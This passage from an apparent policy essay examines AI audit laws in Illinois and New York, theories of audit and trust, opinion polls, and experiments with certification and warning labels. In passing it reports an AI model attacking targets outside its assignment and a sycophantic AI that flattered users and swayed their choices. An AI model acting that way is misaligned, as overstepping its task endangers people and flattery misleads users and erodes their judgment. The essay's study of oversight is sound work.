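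In 2028, Illinois will not require an audit before release either. Before or when it releases a new model, a developer must publish a report that summarises its own risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators took part. The report could state that none did. The yearly audit is not tied to the release date, so a company could release a model in February and update it several times before the auditor arrived in December. The audit could still show whether the company kept its promises over the year, which a test before release can't do.

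### Objections to compulsory audits

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that badly designed assessment could overlook the main causes of risk or the harms that affect people most, and could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The centre, an American civil liberties group, says the scope of New York City's law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. A company can advertise a clean audit even if the auditor examined almost nothing that matters to applicants.

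Supporters can reply that even weak audits give critics something to examine. Researchers could criticise the New York audits because the law made employers publish them, and nobody publishes impact ratios for human recruiters. This reply is convincing for a rule that only requires disclosure, but less so when an audit also brings legal protection, as SB 813 proposed. A weak certificate could then defeat a legal claim by someone the system had harmed. The Hartford boiler company lost money when its inspectors missed a fault, but a certifier would lose much less unless the law made it liable too. Legislators could limit the protection to harms the audit tested for, though companies would then have less reason to opt in.

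The laws also use the word "audit" for very different amounts of work. In New York City it can mean dividing a few numbers in a spreadsheet, and in Illinois it means reviewing a company's compliance for a year. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, argues that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance" that looks rigorous but ignores real risks. Bogen, who also co-wrote the centre's article, wants legislators to say what an assessment is meant to achieve before they choose a method.

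New York's audit is simple, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In Illinois the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but there is no agreement yet on what those are for frontier AI safety. The history of boiler inspection gives some reason to think audits can start before standards are settled, since insurers were inspecting boilers nearly 50 years before engineers published a common code, although those inspectors already knew how boilers failed.

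Qualified auditors are already scarce, so requiring audits by law could push unqualified firms into the work. Illinois has allowed 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audits, which gives firms time to train people. New York's law has created business for auditors, which supports the idea that demand for audits will produce more auditors. But calculating a selection rate takes much less skill than judging whether a developer could contain a dangerous model.

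The cost of audits is a smaller problem for frontier AI than for hiring. By Brundage and colleagues' highest estimate, an AAL-1 audit would cost only 0.12 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that the Illinois audit duty covers. The revenue threshold exempts start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company that built a dangerous model.

New York's law covers private employers generally and lets them share audits to save money, but a shared audit can hide a disparity at one employer. Suppose two employers use the same software, and each has 100 male and 100 female applicants. The first selects 40 of each, and the second selects 40 men and 24 women. Together they select 40% of the men and 32% of the women, a ratio of 0.80, which just meets the four-fifths guideline. A woman applying to the second employer would not learn from the shared audit that its own ratio was 0.60.

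## Do assessments and audits raise public trust?

A shared audit could raise trust in an employer that does not deserve it. For example, a woman who read one with a ratio of 0.80 might trust an employer whose own ratio was 0.60. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, calls audits that encourage trust in the untrustworthy "not worth having". Misplaced trust can benefit a swindler, but it does not help the person who gives it.

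In O'Neill's account, an audit can make an institution behave better, because a bad result has consequences for it, and can give non-experts some evidence for deciding whom to trust. The Gujarat experiment measured the first effect, and most research on trust in AI concerns the second.

### Words and conduct

Pollsters usually measure trust by asking people about it. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, doubts that the answers mean much. People say they distrust the companies that supply their water, medicines and food, but they keep using all three. Drinking tap water when bottled water is easy to buy is better evidence of trust than an answer to a pollster, but drinking it when there is no alternative shows little about trust.

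She also points out that Britain spent decades making its professionals more accountable through audits, targets and league tables, while reported trust in them fell. She suspects that these measures were the wrong remedy. Her evidence is limited because it relies on the same polls that she distrusts, and falling trust could also have caused the demand for audits. Her explanation is still plausible, because the new systems mostly informed regulators and funders, while the public received documents it could not follow or rankings too crude to rely on.

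### Why a credible check should help

The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 how a market can fail when buyers cannot see quality. If half the used cars in a town are good and worth $10,000, the other half are bad and worth $4,000, and buyers cannot tell them apart, buyers will offer about $7,000. Owners who want at least $8,000 for a good car will keep it, so soon only bad cars are for sale and the price falls to $4,000. This hurts honest sellers as well as buyers. Akerlof described institutions that counter the problem, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. Brundage and colleagues hope that audits will help careful AI developers in the same way.

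How much an audit should change someone's mind depends on how often unsafe developers pass it. Suppose a person is 70 per cent sure that a developer is safe, and that the audit passes 95 per cent of safe developers and 20 per cent of unsafe ones (all these figures are invented). Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives:

belief after a pass = (0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.665 ÷ 0.725 ≈ 92%

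The table repeats the calculation for weaker audits that still pass 95 per cent of safe developers.

| Share of unsafe developers that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92% | 13% |
| 50% | 82% | 19% |
| 80% | 73% | 37% |

A pass from the weakest audit adds only about three points, so a sensible reader should hardly react to it.

The middle row also describes a reader who sees a pass and thinks the auditor was equally likely to be strict or lenient. That reader gives a strict auditor too little credit and a lenient one too much. Akerlof's problem then moves from the developers to their auditors, and a strict auditor has trouble charging more for its work. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels would help if readers knew what the levels meant.

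Even a strict audit does not raise average trust by itself. In the first row, 72.5 per cent of developers pass, and the public's belief that they are safe rises to 92 per cent. The other 27.5 per cent fail, and belief that they are safe falls to 13 per cent. The average is still 70 per cent. For people who reason this way, audits shift trust from worse developers to better ones, and average trust rises only if the audits change the developers. If a third of the unsafe ones reformed, 80 per cent of developers would be safe, and average trust could rise to 80 per cent and still be accurate.

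### What people tell pollsters

In a nationally representative 2025 Gallup survey, 72 per cent of Americans said independent experts should test AI systems before release, 48 per cent said the government should, and 37 per cent said the companies themselves should (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a poll of 1,690 adults, published on 13 July, just before the Hugging Face breach became public. It found that 89 per cent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80 per cent wanted federal authority to block a risky system, which the outside testers of GPT-6 Astra could not do.

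Support for evaluating AI before release crosses party lines. The Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1 Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reports that 79 per cent of Kamala Harris voters supported the Trump White House's proposal to do this and 5 per cent opposed it. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that voters preferred compulsory review to voluntary review by nearly three to one, though AIPI campaigns on AI policy and chose the questions.

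Survey questions about safety checks are more informative when they mention a trade-off, because it is easy to agree that somebody should check a dangerous product. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 86 per cent of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9 per cent were opposed. Respondents may still have pictured a more thorough check than four days of testing with question sets.

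Support for testing is different from trust in what has been tested. Few people trust AI, and the figures have moved little:

- The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. More than half were unwilling to trust AI, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025).
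- In Gallup's 2025 survey, 2 per cent of Americans fully trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, and 29 per cent trusted it somewhat.
- Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a survey of 3,152 American adults in June 2026, found trust still low and largely unchanged, although more people were using AI and felt they knew about it.

A separate Gallup (2026) survey with Bentley University found that Americans' attitudes to AI had become less favorable after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. It asked about AI's overall impact, its use by businesses and its effect on jobs, so it could find a change that the other survey did not.

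After the incidents of summer 2026, 74 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that people tended not to expect AI companies to manage the technology responsibly by themselves. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, 73 per cent worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August. If the August sample was about the same size, chance alone could explain the difference. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had barely changed since March.

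These polls cannot show whether audits work. They measure attitudes to AI, or to AI companies, as a whole, while a good audit should make people trust one company more and another less. O'Neill makes a similar point about polls on professions. A person may have little confidence in bank managers in general and a lot in the one they know.

Her doubts about words and conduct also apply to AI. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* (2025) reports that 46 per cent of people in the Melbourne study were willing to trust AI systems, but 66 per cent used AI regularly and 66 per cent relied on its output without checking its accuracy. More than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. For some of these users, a useful audit would make them rely on AI less.

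### Experiments with labels

Researchers have tried to measure the effect of an audit by showing people a label certifying that an AI system has passed one. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302. Labels increased trust and willingness to use AI, especially where the stakes were high. The interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy more readily than those about the AI's performance.

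Later results are less encouraging. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The wording did not significantly affect how they judged three specific scenarios, but those who read "trustworthy" thought the technology was easier to use and were more inclined to see it as benevolent, a human quality. A label can evidently give people a warmer impression of a technology regardless of the evidence behind it.

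In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested certification more directly. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. Each person had one of four advisers: an AI with no information about its quality, an AI certified by TÜV (a German body known for checking cars), an AI mathematically proven to work correctly, or a certified human.

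| Adviser | Average trust, from 1 to 5 | Average amount invested |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| AI, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 |

The differences between the three AI advisers in this table were small enough to be due to chance. The study was large enough to detect a modest effect but could have missed a small one. The proof made people feel they understood the adviser better, even though they never saw the proof. Learning that the investment had gained 10 per cent a year or lost 3 per cent affected trust much more than the adviser's credentials did.

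This result seems at odds with a survey that Tausch and colleagues cite, in which about 71 per cent of investors who had used robo-advisers called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser. People may overestimate how much they care about certification. But the experiment's wording could also explain the difference, because the certified adviser's description said that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. Participants who read that sentence had good reason to give the certificate little weight, and the experiment had no version without it.

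Other studies also conflict. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found mixed preferences in interviews between labels that a company awards itself and labels from a third party, which casts doubt on the assumption that the public sees the difference. The paper also discusses the idea of a tipping point, where labels work best on moderately trustworthy systems because people who already trust a product gain nothing from a label and people who think it is dangerous don't believe the label. If this is right, an audit might do little to raise trust in companies that 74 per cent of the public distrusts.

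In all of these experiments, people saw a label only briefly, usually on an imaginary product. Experiments this short cannot reproduce the meaning that the UL mark on a kettle has acquired over more than a century, as shoppers have seen that certified kettles seldom cause fires. This objection is weaker for the TÜV result, because Germans know the TÜV name well.

### Passengers and the 737 MAX

Aviation provides a real case involving a certified product. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, polls found many Americans reluctant to board the aircraft even once regulators had approved the repairs. Airlines nevertheless returned it to service from December 2020, and passengers flew on it.

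Bookings are poor evidence that recertification restored travellers' confidence. The MAX returned to service during the pandemic, when passenger numbers depended mostly on infection rates and travel restrictions. Travellers choose a flight by route, time and price, many never look up the aircraft type, and the airline can change it after they have paid. In O'Neill's terms, most of them had no practical way to express distrust. Some did when it became easy. The travel site Kayak, which lets users filter out the MAX, reported a jump in use of the filter after the panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines aircraft in January 2024.

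The European agency's decision to do its own review is better evidence about trust in the FAA than the number of passengers, because foreign aviation authorities had the knowledge to judge the FAA's work and the power to refuse its conclusions.

### Audits as ritual

The best-known sceptical account is *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power. Audit had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and public services, and Power argued that it often reassured people without informing them. Auditors usually examine an organisation's system for controlling its work rather than the work itself, and the organisation learns to produce the records they want. Because the quality of an audit is hard to observe, a scandal tends to lead to demands for more audits.

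Power's critique of auditing fits the auditing of military safety cases before the loss of the Nimrod uncomfortably well. The outside audit of internal controls in the White House accord is also the kind he had in mind. O'Neill, who borrows his phrase "audit explosion", adds that targets distort the work they measure. For example, schools have a reason to choose an exam board that sets easier papers.

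Power's critique fits some audits better than others. Audits in Gujarat were a ritual in almost exactly his sense until new rules, which included repeat readings, turned them into real measurements. To judge whether an AI audit is a ritual, an observer can ask whether anyone repeats part of it and whether a bad result has ever changed a decision.

### What people think an audit promises

Accountants have long complained of an expectation gap. Many investors believe a clean audit means a company has no fraud, but the auditor offers only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no serious misstatement. Online shoppers made a similar mistake in a 1999 study, described by Tausch and colleagues, of a web seal that vouched for a shop's business and security practices. Shoppers who saw the seal expected better products, which it did not cover.

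The gap between what the public expects of an assessment and what it covers could be wide for AI. "Independently tested before release" sounds like the kind of check a new drug or a boiler goes through. The AI Security Institute says that independent evaluation supports public confidence, but few people will read its warning that the science is too young for certification. If a tested model later causes a disaster, the public may stop trusting the testers as well as the developer, even if the report was accurate about the little it covered.

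Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that gives the scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning, with fuller versions for boards and some regulators. That would help journalists, insurers and other professional readers. But most people will see only a headline or a badge, and the robo-adviser experiment suggests that a badge with an honest caveat may not reassure them at all.

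O'Neill would rather people get less information if that means they can check it. She thinks people place trust well when they can trace a claim to its source and question that source. Few members of the public can question METR about a report from which Anthropic removed the most informative evidence. But if METR publishes predictions that events can test, the public could at least find out whether it has been right before.

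### When an audit brings bad news

An honest audit will sometimes lower trust. In the Bayesian example, a failure cuts it from 70 per cent to 13. A developer that fails loses trust it did not deserve, which leaves the public better off. Companies do not welcome that loss, which is one reason New York employers kept their audits private. In Washington, the federal testing centre has stopped publishing its findings, so people who might have trusted a model because of its work no longer have those findings to rely on.

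A harder problem is that publication can put a company at a disadvantage when its competitors don't allow it. Suppose one developer lets AISI report that the developer's model attacked targets outside its assignment, while a competitor with a worse model allows no outside testing. A careful reader would treat the competitor's silence as a warning, but someone who reads only headlines may decide that the first company is the dangerous one. The competitor might also suffer a little, since O'Neill observed that newspapers treat untrustworthy professionals, such as Enron's auditors, as typical of their profession. Either way, the company that allowed testing gets no reward for it. Requiring every frontier developer to publish on the same terms would remove much of the disadvantage.

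Bad news about an AI system may also change what people say about it more than how they act. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which 2,610 people used a sycophantic AI system, one that flattered them and agreed too readily. They saw either no label, a notice that they were dealing with an AI, or a warning that it was sycophantic, with or without a description of the effects. The notice made no detectable difference. The two warnings lowered people's moral trust in the system by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and their trust in its performance by 0.11.

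These effects are small. At 0.18 standard deviations, a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would report less trust than a randomly chosen person who saw no label about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the warning had no effect. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any effect under 0.15 as too small to matter. The warnings had even less effect on how far people followed the system's advice. People can evidently read that an AI flatters its users, report trusting it less and still take its advice, so an auditor who finds a dangerous fault cannot count on the public to act on the report.
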